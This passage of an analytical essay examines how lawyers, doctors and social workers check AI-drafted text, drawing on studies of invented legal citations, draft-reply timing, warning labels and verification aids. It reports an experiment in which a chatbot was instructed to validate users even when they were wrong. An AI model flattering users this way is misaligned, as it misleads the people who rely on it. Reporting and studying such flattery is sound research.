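The court orders contain little about lawyers who use AI without getting into trouble, but interviews give some idea of what one group of them thinks. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), Cheong, Liu and colleagues interviewed 17 people from March 2025 to March 2026. All worked in American public defence, which provides lawyers for criminal defendants who can't afford one. Sixteen were current or former public defenders, including six law professors, and the other was an investigator.

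The lawyers wanted AI most for reviewing evidence, such as transcribing and summarising large volumes of digital records. They saw a narrower role for it in legal research and writing, where they insisted on strict manual checks, and thought it least suited to courtroom work and defence strategy.

The defenders' greater comfort with evidence review than with legal research makes sense if the main worry is false statements. If an AI summary mentions a remark in a police recording, a lawyer can check it by playing that part. But if the summary leaves out the moment that helps her client, she can find it only by going through the recording herself. Evidence review may therefore carry a greater risk of harmful omissions than legal research.

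Most of the participants (59%) had never used AI professionally, so their insistence on verification is mainly a statement of principle and doesn't show how carefully they would check dozens of AI drafts a month. They were also volunteers, and Cheong and colleagues had trouble finding them despite emailing more than 150 lawyers.

Some of their comments concern how well a public defender could check a draft. One, who takes public defence cases in private practice, can't afford Westlaw, one of the two main legal research services, and relies on a free database from the state bar. Another works in an office that tells its staff to avoid AI outside Westlaw and its rival Lexis. That rule may reduce invented cases, but staff still need to check the output. Earlier research cited by Cheong and colleagues found that the two services' AI tools gave incorrect information 17% to 34% of the time, compared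 with 43% for GPT-4. The versions tested are now old, but Vaquill found that, of the 117 American lawyer entries in which courts had named the AI tool, roughly 30 to 40 involved a product sold to lawyers.

All the participants worried about confidentiality and said they would never put information that could identify a client into an AI system unless their office had approved the system or it had passed a strict confidentiality review. This protects the client's secrets, but the AI then drafts without the facts of the case. The lawyer has to adapt the text to the client and can't rely on it to cover problems that depend on the missing facts.

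Legal aid staff, who help with civil matters such as evictions, seem to have limited the risk by choosing their tasks carefully. In a field study published in 2024, Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim gave 91 of them access to AI tools and found that they kept to lower-risk tasks. This limits the harm from an error even if the reviewer misses it. The study used an earlier generation of models, though, and staff may have tried riskier work as the tools improved.

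### The opponent, the judge and the letter of advice

A lawyer's review is rarely the last check on a court filing. The other side has reason to look for mistakes, knows the dispute and can read the same judgments. The judge has to decide whether the argument is right, which should mean reading the main cases.

Neither is dependable. In *Leiske* and in *LeTennier*, the New York mortgage case with at least 23 invented citations, the opponents pointed out the problem. In *Noland* the opponents answered the brief without noticing that nearly all its quotations were invented, and seem to have learned of it only when the court asked for an explanation. In *Lacey* both sides filed their briefs at the same time, so the insurer's lawyers had no chance to object before Wilner began reading. The false quotations in *Fletcher* were in a reply brief, usually the last brief on an appeal, and the court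 raised them about three months after the lawyer filed it.

The *Noland* court gave opponents a small incentive to find and report false citations. It found the appeal frivolous but refused to award the opponents their legal fees, partly because they hadn't alerted it to the false citations (WisBlawg, 2025). It also noted that they had never documented their fees, so they might have gone without the money anyway. Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer’s Duty* (2025) argues that lawyers should now look for an opponent's AI errors as a form of financial self-defence. That is sound advice, but the court didn't create a duty to look.

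The false citations had persuaded Judge Wilner, or at least interested him, and he discovered they were false when he looked them up to learn more. He wrote that the invented material had almost ended up in a judicial order. It might have if he had found the argument too obvious to need further reading. Judges make these mistakes too. Cheong and colleagues report that of the 1,345 incidents in one tracker in April 2026, 509 involved lawyers, 803 involved people representing themselves and 16 involved judges.

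Opponents and judges are also much more likely to catch some faults than others. An opponent gains by exposing a false quotation, but has good reason to keep quiet about a strong argument that the draft left out or a point that it conceded needlessly. Judges sometimes notice such gaps, but the *Noland* court said its role wasn't to act as a party's backup lawyer. The client's own lawyer may be the only person both able and willing to object to the omissions that Hicks describes.

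Even when a judge catches an error, the client may already have lost something. Wilner kept invented law out of his order, but Mrs Lacey still didn't get the documents.

A letter of advice has none of these later readers. Suppose a legal aid lawyer approves an AI-drafted letter telling a tenant that she has 30 days to respond to an eviction claim, when she has 10. The landlord's lawyer never sees the letter and would have no reason to correct it. No judge sees it unless the tenant misses the deadline and tries to explain why. The tenant asked for advice because she didn't know the rule, so she has nothing to compare the letter with. The same applies to an accused person deciding whether to plead guilty based on a letter about the likely sentence. The judge will ask whether the plea is voluntary, but will not normally read the lawyer's advice.

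The *Noland* judges seem to have had something like this in mind when they wrote that they had caught the fabrications in the briefs, but that elsewhere people believe such fabrications, which become "law" in some people's minds. Charlotin can count the failures in court filings because most filings are public. Nobody knows how often fabrications are believed in lawyers' letters of advice, because those letters are confidential.

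## How workload affects the check

A lawyer who knows how to check a citation may still skip steps because she has a hearing in the morning. Lack of time is an obvious explanation for poor review, but "workload" can mean the time a professional spends on drafts, the mental effort the work seems to take, or the number of drafts waiting, and these don't always increase or decrease together.

In the cataract study, surgeons rated revising a draft through typed instructions as the least demanding way to answer a patient, and writing from scratch as the most demanding. Yet they took an average of 46.4 seconds per answer with instructions, compared with 27.9 seconds when they could edit the draft directly. The scoping review by Guo and colleagues, which covered 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, similarly found that time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

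Editing an AI draft also takes a different kind of effort from writing one. One surgeon told Sharma and colleagues that when she wrote from scratch she kept wondering, "Am I forgetting something?" Another described the AI drafts as "a maze of information" in which he had to decide what to add and what to delete. A doctor sorting through existing text may be less likely to ask what is missing from it. If so, some of the relief comes from no longer checking for omissions, though the study didn't test this.

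A professional's total workload can grow even when AI drafts make each reply faster. Suppose a doctor answers 20 messages a day at six minutes each, which takes two hours. If AI drafts cut the time to five minutes per message and her clinic sends her ten more messages a day in response, she will spend two and a half hours.

### Where the cataract surgeons saved their time

The surgeons took 52.0 seconds on average to write an answer and 27.9 seconds to review a draft. Reviewing therefore seems to have nearly halved the work, except when they edited the draft directly. Those 34 drafts took 50.2 seconds each, about as long as writing an answer.

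The surgeons spent an average of about 21 seconds on each of the 110 drafts they approved unchanged. All 144 drafts took about 4,018 seconds (144 × 27.9), and the 34 edited ones took about 1,707 of those (34 × 50.2), which leaves 2,311 seconds for the other 110.

If every answer would otherwise have taken 52 seconds to write, the surgeons saved about 3,470 seconds in total, about 3,410 of them on the drafts they left alone and only about a minute on the 34 they edited. The edited drafts may have answered harder questions, whose answers would have taken longer than average to write, in which case editing saved somewhat more. Editing through instructions seems to have taken longer than writing an answer from scratch, since the drafts surgeons revised this way took 85.3 seconds each.

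A surgeon who spends 21 seconds checking a draft of about 350 characters has only three or four seconds to think beyond the time needed for reading. The draft is roughly 60 words long, which takes about 15 seconds to read silently at an ordinary adult speed of 240 words a minute. Reading the patient's question takes another two or three seconds.

A few seconds is enough to catch some errors. An experienced surgeon can see that the fasting rule is wrong as she reads it. But in that time she would struggle to work out what a complete answer should contain, and she couldn't look anything up. The doctor with the message about the feverish girl would need longer just to open the immunisation record.

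Surgeons probably spent less than 21 seconds on most of the drafts they left unchanged. The times in the direct-editing group had a standard deviation of 39.9 seconds, larger than their average, which usually means a few answers took minutes and many took only moments. Some may have approved drafts after little more than a glance, while others may have spent a minute on a draft and found nothing to change.

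### San Diego, New York and Dartmouth

The earliest good timings from a working hospital system come from a summer 2023 trial of Epic's drafting tool at UC San Diego Health. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) compared 52 primary care physicians who volunteered for the tool with 70 who didn't. They randomly assigned 25 of the volunteers to get the tool immediately and the other 27 to get it three weeks later.

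With the tool switched on, physicians spent 21.8% longer reading before they began a reply (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%). Time spent on the reply itself fell by 5.9%, but the uncertainty range ran from a 16.6% fall to a 6.2% rise, so there may have been no change. Their replies were 17.9% longer.

Among the volunteers who started first, the median reading time rose only slightly, from 26 seconds to 31. Two of the drafts printed in the article are 103 and 160 words long, and would take about 26 and 40 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. The physicians therefore can't usually have read drafts of that length in full before deciding how to reply. They may have read them after clicking "Start with Draft", which the software counted as time spent replying, and some messages may not have had a draft.

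In the New York study of software logs, replies that started from an AI draft had a median response time of 331 seconds, about 7% less than the 355 seconds for replies written from scratch, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. However, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* also reports a slight increase in the number of steps in the software.

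The New York professionals may have had to read many drafts to save those 24 seconds, because the tool also drafted replies to many messages that nobody answered. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes the researchers' estimate that reading both the message and the draft takes 135% longer than reading the message alone. If a message takes 20 seconds to read, the draft adds another 27. In that case, a professional loses more time reading a draft she doesn't use than she saves by starting a reply from one. The researchers couldn't tell how often people read the drafts they didn't use.

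The San Diego and New York results seem to conflict on whether drafts save time, but the studies made different comparisons. The San Diego study compared physicians with and without access to the tool, so its figures include time spent on drafts that the physicians didn't use. The New York study compared replies that started from a draft with replies that didn't, and the professionals chose when to use a draft. They probably used one when it was good or the message was simple, and those replies might have been quick to write anyway. The studies also seem to have timed different parts of the work, since the median New York reply took more than three times as long as the San Diego medians for reading and replying combined.

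According to TechTarget, the New York researchers also observed that drafts let support staff handle more of the messages. That would shorten the doctors' queues, but it could hand the checking to people with less medical knowledge.

In *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (July 2026), Dartmouth announced an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians and warned that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing their own replies. The worry is reasonable, but the researchers did not time anyone, and the announcement leaves measuring editing time to future work.

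Seegmiller and colleagues estimated how much editing the drafts would need. They used about 144,000 of the conversations to train models and drew their test messages from the rest. A separate AI model then compared each draft, sentence by sentence, with a clinician's reply to the same message, and counted what the clinician would have to add and delete to turn the draft into that reply. The best drafts would have reduced the editing by 25% to 26%, compared with starting from nothing. Drafts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model in the test, covered 43% of what the clinicians' replies contained, but only 20% of the drafts' text matched anything in those replies, so a clinician who wanted her own reply would have to delete the other 80%.

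Clinicians' replies were no better as drafts for their colleagues, reducing the editing by only 24%. So a low score doesn't mean that a draft is bad, because two competent doctors can answer the same message quite differently. The method also assumes that doctors edit until the text matches what they would have written. But the cataract surgeons left some drafts they mildly disagreed with unchanged, so the Dartmouth figures probably overestimate how much editing doctors will do.

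A count of edits doesn't show which edits matter. Dartmouth describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that she might need to change her diet because of the medication. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant.

Tim Burdick, a family doctor and one of the researchers, guesses that doctors will have to edit less than 30% of a draft for it to help substantially, and says that editing 75% may take longer than writing. By that estimate, even the best drafts in the study would bring little benefit, since they left about 74% of the editing to do. Burdick is more hopeful about models trained with the team's own method, which he says could save a busy clinician an hour or two a day. That seems optimistic. If a reply takes 355 seconds to write, as in New York, and the time falls in proportion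 to the editing, a 26% cut saves 92 seconds. The clinician would have to answer about 39 messages a day to save an hour.

Newer systems may need less editing. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated draft replies to 51 messages from cancer patients. They expected to edit drafts from two newer hospital-run systems less than Epic's drafts. The newer drafts were better mainly in completeness and empathy, with smaller gains in correctness. Doctors may therefore be tempted to send more of these drafts unchanged, even though they contain only slightly fewer false statements. The study didn't measure whether anyone saved time.

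### The verification-value paradox

Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that proper checking will often use up most of the time that AI saves lawyers. The argument starts from two premises. The first is that generative AI reproduces patterns from its training data and has no built-in connection to the facts, so any statement in a draft may be false. The second is that lawyers can't see how the system arrived at its answer, so they can't judge the answer by inspecting the reasoning. Because lawyers also have duties of honesty and must not mislead a court, they have to verify whatever they use, and check more carefully when the text is more important.

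LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* quotes Yuvaraj's argument that the net value of AI is the gain in efficiency minus the cost of manually verifying the output, including its completeness and relevance. Yuvaraj doesn't think automated checking solves the problem, because the checking tool may have the same flaws. He concludes that the net value will often be negligible.

The invented quotations in *Noland* support the first premise, and few lawyers would dispute the duty to check. The last step is weak, because verification can be necessary and slow without taking about as much time as the AI saves. Yuvaraj offers this step as a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), and argues that mistakes become more harmful as people trust AI more. That is a good reason to verify, but it isn't evidence of how many hours verification takes.

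An LLRX article describes a hypothetical research task that would normally take a lawyer ten hours and that an AI system completes with 25 citations. It suggests that checking the citations could take eight hours or more, or at least 19 minutes each. At five minutes each, the lawyer would finish in about two hours and save most of the original ten. Either pace is possible, because confirming that a case exists takes seconds, while reading a long judgment closely may take an hour.

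Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that lawyers already have to check everything, including memos by junior colleagues. On this view, only the additional checking should count against AI, because a lawyer who did the research herself would also have had to read the cases. A British practitioner replied in the comments that AI adds the job of searching for a case that doesn't exist. That search is usually short, but the practitioner also makes a stronger point about what AI leaves out. To find a leading case missing from the draft, the lawyer may have to repeat much of the research, and then she has saved very little work.

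Law Journal Newsletters (2026) describes checking as light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work. A lawyer needs only a few seconds to read an AI-drafted email that reschedules a meeting, and a phone call will fix a mistake in it. Even within a brief, some citations need less checking than others. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) suggests that software could save lawyers time by separating the easy checks from the difficult question of whether a case supports the point. But it warns that lawyers who accept the AI's explanation of why a case fits may miss errors.

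How much checking is worthwhile depends on how many errors it catches and how much harm each would do. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) examines this in an experiment in which AI models seem to have played the reviewers, so it is weak evidence of how professionals behave. The reviewers checked business briefs, of which 30% were faulty. When the researchers told them the true rate, they looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When told that only 3% were faulty, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs.

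Under the values the experiment assigned, skipping the checks saved 21 minutes per brief, but each error that got through led to a loss of 600 minutes. The average loss was therefore 135 minutes per brief (0.225 × 600), far more than the saving. If each error had led to a loss of only 60 minutes, the average loss would have been 13.5 minutes per brief, and the reviewers would have been right to check less.

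This is a better guide than a rule that lawyers must verify everything equally, but it doesn't account for who is harmed when a check is skipped. If a legal aid lawyer saves a few minutes by not checking a filing deadline, her client may lose a home.

### Social workers who check for minutes or hours

Social workers face a similar choice when software records a meeting with a child or family and writes it up for the official file. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, asked social workers how they check these records. It interviewed 39 social workers and managers across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation.

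In *Scribe and prejudice?*, the Institute's associate director, Parker (2026), reports that some social workers spent a few minutes checking a record and others hours. Oliver Bruff, a researcher on the project, describes the extremes in the transcript of CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* Some read the text for about two minutes, looked for glaring errors and pasted it into the council's system. Others went through it line by line and said the tool saved them no time at all.

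The people who checked line by line had met Yuvaraj's paradox in their own work. The drafts did contain errors. One AI-written record described symptoms of suicidal ideation that nobody had mentioned in the conversation, and the social worker removed the description before it reached the file. None of the interviewees thought such errors were getting through in their own records, but some had seen possible ones in their colleagues' work.

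The interviews don't establish that heavy caseloads cause the two-minute checks. Rowley's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the Institute's report as saying that social workers' views of the tools' reliability "vary significantly" and that some were less aware of the risks. A social worker who trusts the tool may check quickly even when they have time. Some of the variation in checking times may also come from the length of the records, since a note of a phone call takes less checking than a full assessment.

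Managers can affect how much time staff have for review. Parker argues that councils should protect the time these tools save so that social workers can use it for checking. Most of the social workers felt they still decided how to spend the saved time, but one team leader thought councils might later use it to raise caseloads or speed up appointments.

Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, told the CELCIS webinar that his council had ruled out giving social workers more cases, although some other areas had seen a chance to do so. In his council's pilot, staff saved up to nine hours a week on average. An earlier review had found that the council's children and families staff were working nine hours a week more than they were paid for. If the same holds across the service, a saving of that size might only end the unpaid overtime and leave no extra time for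 more careful checking.

Morgan also requires staff to edit every note, and first-line managers check that records are personal to the child or family and don't look AI-written. Neither rule ensures that anyone verifies the facts. A social worker can meet the editing requirement by changing one sentence, and a manager who wasn't at the meeting can't judge whether the record describes it accurately.

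### Experiments with time pressure

Testing whether workload weakens the check means varying the workload and counting the errors that get through. The closest experiment concerns estimates from tissue samples rather than written drafts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample and then saw an AI system's estimate, in some cases under time pressure. The important threshold was 25%.

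In 38 of 560 AI-assisted judgements, or about 7%, an expert who had been on the correct side of that line moved to the wrong side after seeing the AI's answer. In another 29, the AI's answer led an expert to correct a mistake. The 7% rate was about the same with and without time pressure, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth under pressure. The researchers had to drop some data and relied on descriptive statistics for this part, so the difference could be due to chance. Like the percentages from the lung pathology trial, the 7% isn't a miss rate.

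Time pressure could easily harm the review of a letter more than the review of a single percentage. An expert can take in a percentage at a glance, even in a hurry. But a reply to a patient may contain eight or ten claims, and a hurried doctor can stop checking after the third.

Workload could plausibly explain why professionals miss errors in written drafts, but the studies from San Diego, New York and Dartmouth did not test this. None of them assigned professionals long or short queues and compared the errors they missed. Checking can be poor even without a long queue, since the doctors in Biro's study missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts in a session of only 18 messages.

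Ordinary hospital logs can't easily show whether workload affects how carefully doctors check drafts. If doctors with the most messages waiting also made the fewest corrections, the long queues might have made them careless, or the hospital might have given its busiest doctors the simplest messages. The opposite pattern would be just as hard to interpret, because doctors who open the record for every draft will fall behind and have longer queues.

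## Whether warnings and checking aids help

A hospital that can't shorten its doctors' queues can still change what they see next to an AI draft. The cheapest addition is a warning, which can take four forms. A general notice is the same reminder on every draft that AI can make mistakes. A task warning names a kind of work the tool does badly, such as calculating a child's dose. A case-specific signal flags one draft or passage, for example with a red mark beside a sentence about a girl's vaccinations. A recipient label in the finished text shows the reader, such as the girl's mother, that AI helped to write it.

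Whether a warning works depends on what researchers measure. A warning may lower the doctor's trust in the software or lead her to open the immunisation record more often, but the girl is safer only if the doctor also corrects more of the drafts that are wrong. The doctor might distrust the tool and still send its reply because she is in a hurry, or she might check the vaccinations and overlook the missing question about a rash. Many studies measure only trust and checking, which are easier to measure than errors caught.

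### Notices that apply to every draft

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable. One group saw no banner above the chat, and another saw "This chatbot is AI, not human". Two more groups saw a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and for one of them the banner added that this harms relationships and well-being.

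The plain AI label had no measurable effect. The flattery warnings lowered people's moral trust in the chatbot slightly, by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations. An effect of 0.18 means that the average person who saw the warning trusted the chatbot less than about 57% of people who saw none did, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. But people who saw the warnings were about as sure as everyone else that they had been in the right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends.

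The warnings' effects on people's opinion of the chatbot and on its influence over them may differ less than the paper's title suggests. The warnings lowered people's belief that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, and lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by only slightly more, 0.11. The effect on belief could be due to chance, but the uncertainty ranges run from a fall of about 0.2 to a very slight rise, so the experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit. Participants also had no faulty text to correct, so the experiment offers only indirect evidence about reviewing drafts.

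In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, 1,223 people read a misleading AI-written article. An advance warning about AI as a source lowered their general trust in AI text but did not significantly reduce the article's effect on their reasoning. A standard disclaimer had no effect either. Debunking the article's content worked better, but a hospital can do this for a draft only if it already knows which sentence is wrong.

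A longer explanation may help no more than a banner. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave final-year school pupils maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, half of it wrong. The pupils followed the wrong advice 52.1% of the time, and those who had first read a text on how ChatGPT works and where it fails did no better.

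The best evidence for warnings comes from *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Participants looked for an invented disease by judging whether tissue images contained more dark or light cells, with suggestions from a simulated AI system that made systematic mistakes. In one experiment with 175 university students, some were told that the system was wrong 20% of the time, others that it was right 80% of the time, and the rest were told nothing about its accuracy. Students told the error rate followed fewer wrong suggestions than those told the equivalent accuracy rate. In another experiment, a general warning made people less likely to adopt the system's bias. Even so, people working with the AI made more errors than people working without it.

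These warnings may have worked because anyone who looked at the cells could see when the AI was wrong, so a warning only had to make people look. But a doctor can't tell whether "her vaccinations are up to date" is true by reading it more carefully. A general notice probably helps most with faults visible on the page, such as another patient's name, and least with faults the doctor can find only by checking the record or thinking of a question the draft leaves out.

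### Warnings about one kind of task

A more specific warning can increase checking, but only if people believe it. Scientific American describes an experiment at Boston University in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The students then used it for both tasks. Those warned about the summaries were significantly more likely to verify them, but the warning about mathematics had no significant effect. Few students checked the mathematical answers.

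Some students said they already trusted AI's mathematics. Others said they had checked less because of the time limit, which the researchers had included to imitate real deadlines. Chi B. Vu, one of the researchers, wrote that the message "was overridden by competing pressures and trust in certain tasks". Doctors who have seen their hospital's AI tool write many good replies could similarly disregard a warning that it is poor at asking patients questions.

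The experiment mainly measured checking, and a student who opens a source may still miss where the summary differs from it. A lawyer can likewise open a judgment and overlook that the court decided the opposite of what the draft says. Task warnings also go out of date as models improve. Models have become much better at mathematics, for example, and a doctor who finds that one warning no longer holds may start to ignore the others.

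Trust matters to how many errors people correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Those with a more favourable attitude to AI corrected fewer of its errors. People also corrected fewer errors when doing so took extra effort, which a warning does not reduce.

### How far students and the public can stand in for professionals

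None of the people in these experiments was a professional reviewing a draft for a real recipient. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* found much weaker automation bias among experts doing their own work, which is a reason to expect different results from professionals. Members of the public paid a few dollars to take a survey have little reason to act on a warning. A notice that failed with them might work better with a doctor, who has a patient and a licence to think about.

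It might also do worse, because she has probably seen the same notice hundreds of times above drafts that were fine, while the people in these experiments were seeing theirs for the first time. The tissue task also needed no training, so we can't tell from the students' success whether a warning helps a doctor recognise an emergency that a draft has missed.

Studies of students and the public are useful for choosing which warnings to try on professionals, but they can't show how many errors those warnings would remove from letters to patients or clients.

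### The label that a patient sees

In the San Diego trial by Tai-Seale and colleagues, replies to patients included by default the line "Part of this message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed by the doctor's name. One of the drafts printed in the article already ends with this line, naming an employee of Epic. The software had therefore added the line before anyone had reviewed or edited the text.

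In the printed examples, the line was true when the reply went out because the physicians had changed the draft substantially. But the same line goes out when a doctor sends a draft without reading it. Many doctors in Biro's experiment sent faulty drafts unchanged. On those replies, "edited" would have been false, and nobody could have told from the text whether "reviewed" was true.

The line probably makes the mother less likely to question the reply, because she reads that a doctor has checked it. That is reasonable if the doctor opened the immunisation record, but harmful if she didn't. Software could add "edited" only when the words have changed, but it has no comparable way to confirm a review. An accurate label would state that AI helped to draft the reply and that the named doctor is responsible for it, which is true however carefully the doctor read it.

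Even an accurate label has drawbacks. In *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people, readers who were told beforehand that AI had generated a public health message found it less credible and retained 17% less of the information. Hiding the use of AI was risky too, since people who found out afterwards thought considerably less of the source. A patient who discounts a labelled reply may therefore discount good advice along with bad. The label also appears only after the doctor has approved the reply, so it can't help the doctor catch errors.

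### A traffic light for each draft

A case-specific signal could help doctors spend their limited time on the drafts most likely to be wrong. The second Lahore trial, registered as *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests such a signal on doctors. It follows the 2025 trial in which wrong advice misled doctors who had received 20 hours of AI training.

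The researchers planned to recruit 50 doctors, all with at least ten hours of such training, and give them about 75 minutes to work through six written cases with ready-made advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three cases would contain deliberate errors. Doctors in the control group would see the advice as plain text. The others would first see ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and then a coloured light next to each piece of advice.

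Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) set the colour of the light by rating their confidence in the advice. The light is red if their average rating is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but under 100%, and green only if all three are completely confident. For example, if ChatGPT scored 85% on the standard tests, an average rating of 80% would give a red light and an average of 95% an orange one. A standard AI safety warning stays on the screen even when the light is green.

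The registry entry contains no results, so it doesn't show whether the doctors with the light avoided more errors. Those doctors also see the accuracy figure, so a better score could come from either. Vicente and Matute's experiment suggests that displaying the share of wrong answers instead would have been more effective. The main outcome is a score for the whole diagnostic argument, including the findings for and against each diagnosis, and a doctor could raise it without rejecting the planted error. The doctor's choice of the most likely diagnosis, a secondary outcome, is closer to a count of errors caught.

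The light can also be wrong. If all three models make the same mistake, the doctor sees green next to wrong advice. GPT-5.1 rates advice that came from ChatGPT-5.1, so it may well miss the same errors. Wrong advice is more likely to get an orange light than a green one. Orange is less misleading, but it is of little use if most sound advice is orange too. A red light on sound advice may lead the doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis. The researchers planned to compare results by colour, but with only six cases, the comparison will depend heavily on one or two of them.

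Agreement among models is especially poor at revealing errors they make confidently. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking uncertain passages in AI text, warns that uncertainty measured this way is lowest when a model repeats the same false claim every time. It adds that readers may assume somebody has checked the unmarked text.

Warnings about omissions are even less reliable. An automated judge tested by Fox and colleagues flagged 8.3% of the clinical notes with a missing fact, but also 6.5% of the sound ones, so its flags barely helped to identify incomplete notes. For wrong statements, it flagged 51.3% of the faulty texts and 10% of the sound ones. The checker that Chen and colleagues ran on draft replies to patients also raised false alarms, reporting seven privacy or security errors in 100 drafts where the physician reviewers found none.

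*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives some direct evidence of what doctors do when a reassuring signal is wrong. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer from an assistant built on the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout, with links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each source supported the assistant's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

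In 48 instances, a physician had answered correctly and the assistant was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 instances where none of the sources seemed to support the assistant's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source did.

The physicians judged for themselves whether a source supported the answer, so apparent support was not randomly assigned. Physicians already inclined to believe an answer may find support for it more readily, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference. But the difference is large enough to make false reassurance a serious concern.

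Signals can also make people reject good advice. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes research on three measures against over-reliance. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some set-ups, but they generally didn't make people better at relying on the AI only when it was right. Some participants became more confident after making a poor decision.

### Links from each claim to its source

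A link to the source lets the doctor verify a sentence more quickly, but doesn't indicate whether the sentence can be trusted. If clicking on "her vaccinations are up to date" opened the girl's immunisation record at the right page, a check that now takes a minute would take a few seconds. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), earlier research found that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when verifying the output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

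*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of helping people check AI-generated answers. In the study, 162 American adults judged answers about news articles on threatened animals, and the researchers made about 30% of the answers wrong on purpose. Some participants got the whole article, others the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the rest an AI-written explanation of whether the answer was right.

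| What participants saw | Seconds per correct judgement | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 | about 74% | about 91% |
| Three matching paragraphs | 33 | about 81% | about 84% |
| AI explanation | 25 | about 40% | about 98% |

The last two columns are calculated from each group's published overall accuracy and acceptance rate, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy hardly differed (86%, 83% and 81%), because people with the AI explanation accepted nearly all the right answers as well as most of the wrong ones. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would miss that this group let through more than twice as many errors as either of the others.

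The explanations were an unfavourable test of AI help because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, even the wrong ones. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer. A model that really checked would probably do better. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, people with the whole text did best, though their lead over the group with three paragraphs could be due to chance. That fits the difficulty with omissions, since a reviewer who sees only an excerpt can't tell what else the source contains.

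Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the AI provided sources. This is compatible with the dermatology results, because sources help when people can see that they don't support a wrong answer and mislead when they seem to support it. In Chanda's study, the physicians judged that only 60.6% of the individual sources supported the accompanying answer, so there was often a mismatch to notice. An icon that only indicates that a source exists gives the reviewer nothing to compare. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) warns that such an icon may falsely reassure users, while an interface that demands constant checking burdens them.

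Chanda and colleagues tested links on professionals, but every physician saw them, so the study can't show how many errors the links prevented. In a 2021 study, Norkute and colleagues found that highlighting the source text of legal summaries increased legal experts' trust and shortened their editing. But experts who trust a summary more and edit it faster may also miss more of its mistakes.

### Lists of what may be missing

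To spot omissions, a reviewer needs something to compare the draft with. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a prototype that provides this. A deposition is a witness's sworn testimony before trial, and the nine transcripts used in the paper average about 3,760 lines. Without the prototype, a lawyer would have to read the whole transcript to find out what an AI summary leaves out.

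The prototype first extracts every self-contained fact from the transcript, with its page and line. It then marks each fact as present, partly present or missing in the summary. The lawyer sees a list of the missing facts, decides which matter and can click on any of them to read the testimony. The tool also marks claims in the summary that go beyond their source. In one example, the summary mentions a $10 million life insurance policy, but the cited testimony gives only the amount.

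This lets the lawyer read what the draft omits instead of having to think of it herself. Listing the facts first also improved detection when Fox and colleagues tried it with AI judges, which suggests the basic method is sound. But Claude 3 Haiku, an older and fairly small model, does the comparing, and any fact that the extraction misses will be missing from the list too. The list also can't contain a question that nobody asked the witness. For the same reason, a similar tool for patient messages could list facts from the girl's record, but it couldn't show whether she is drinking.

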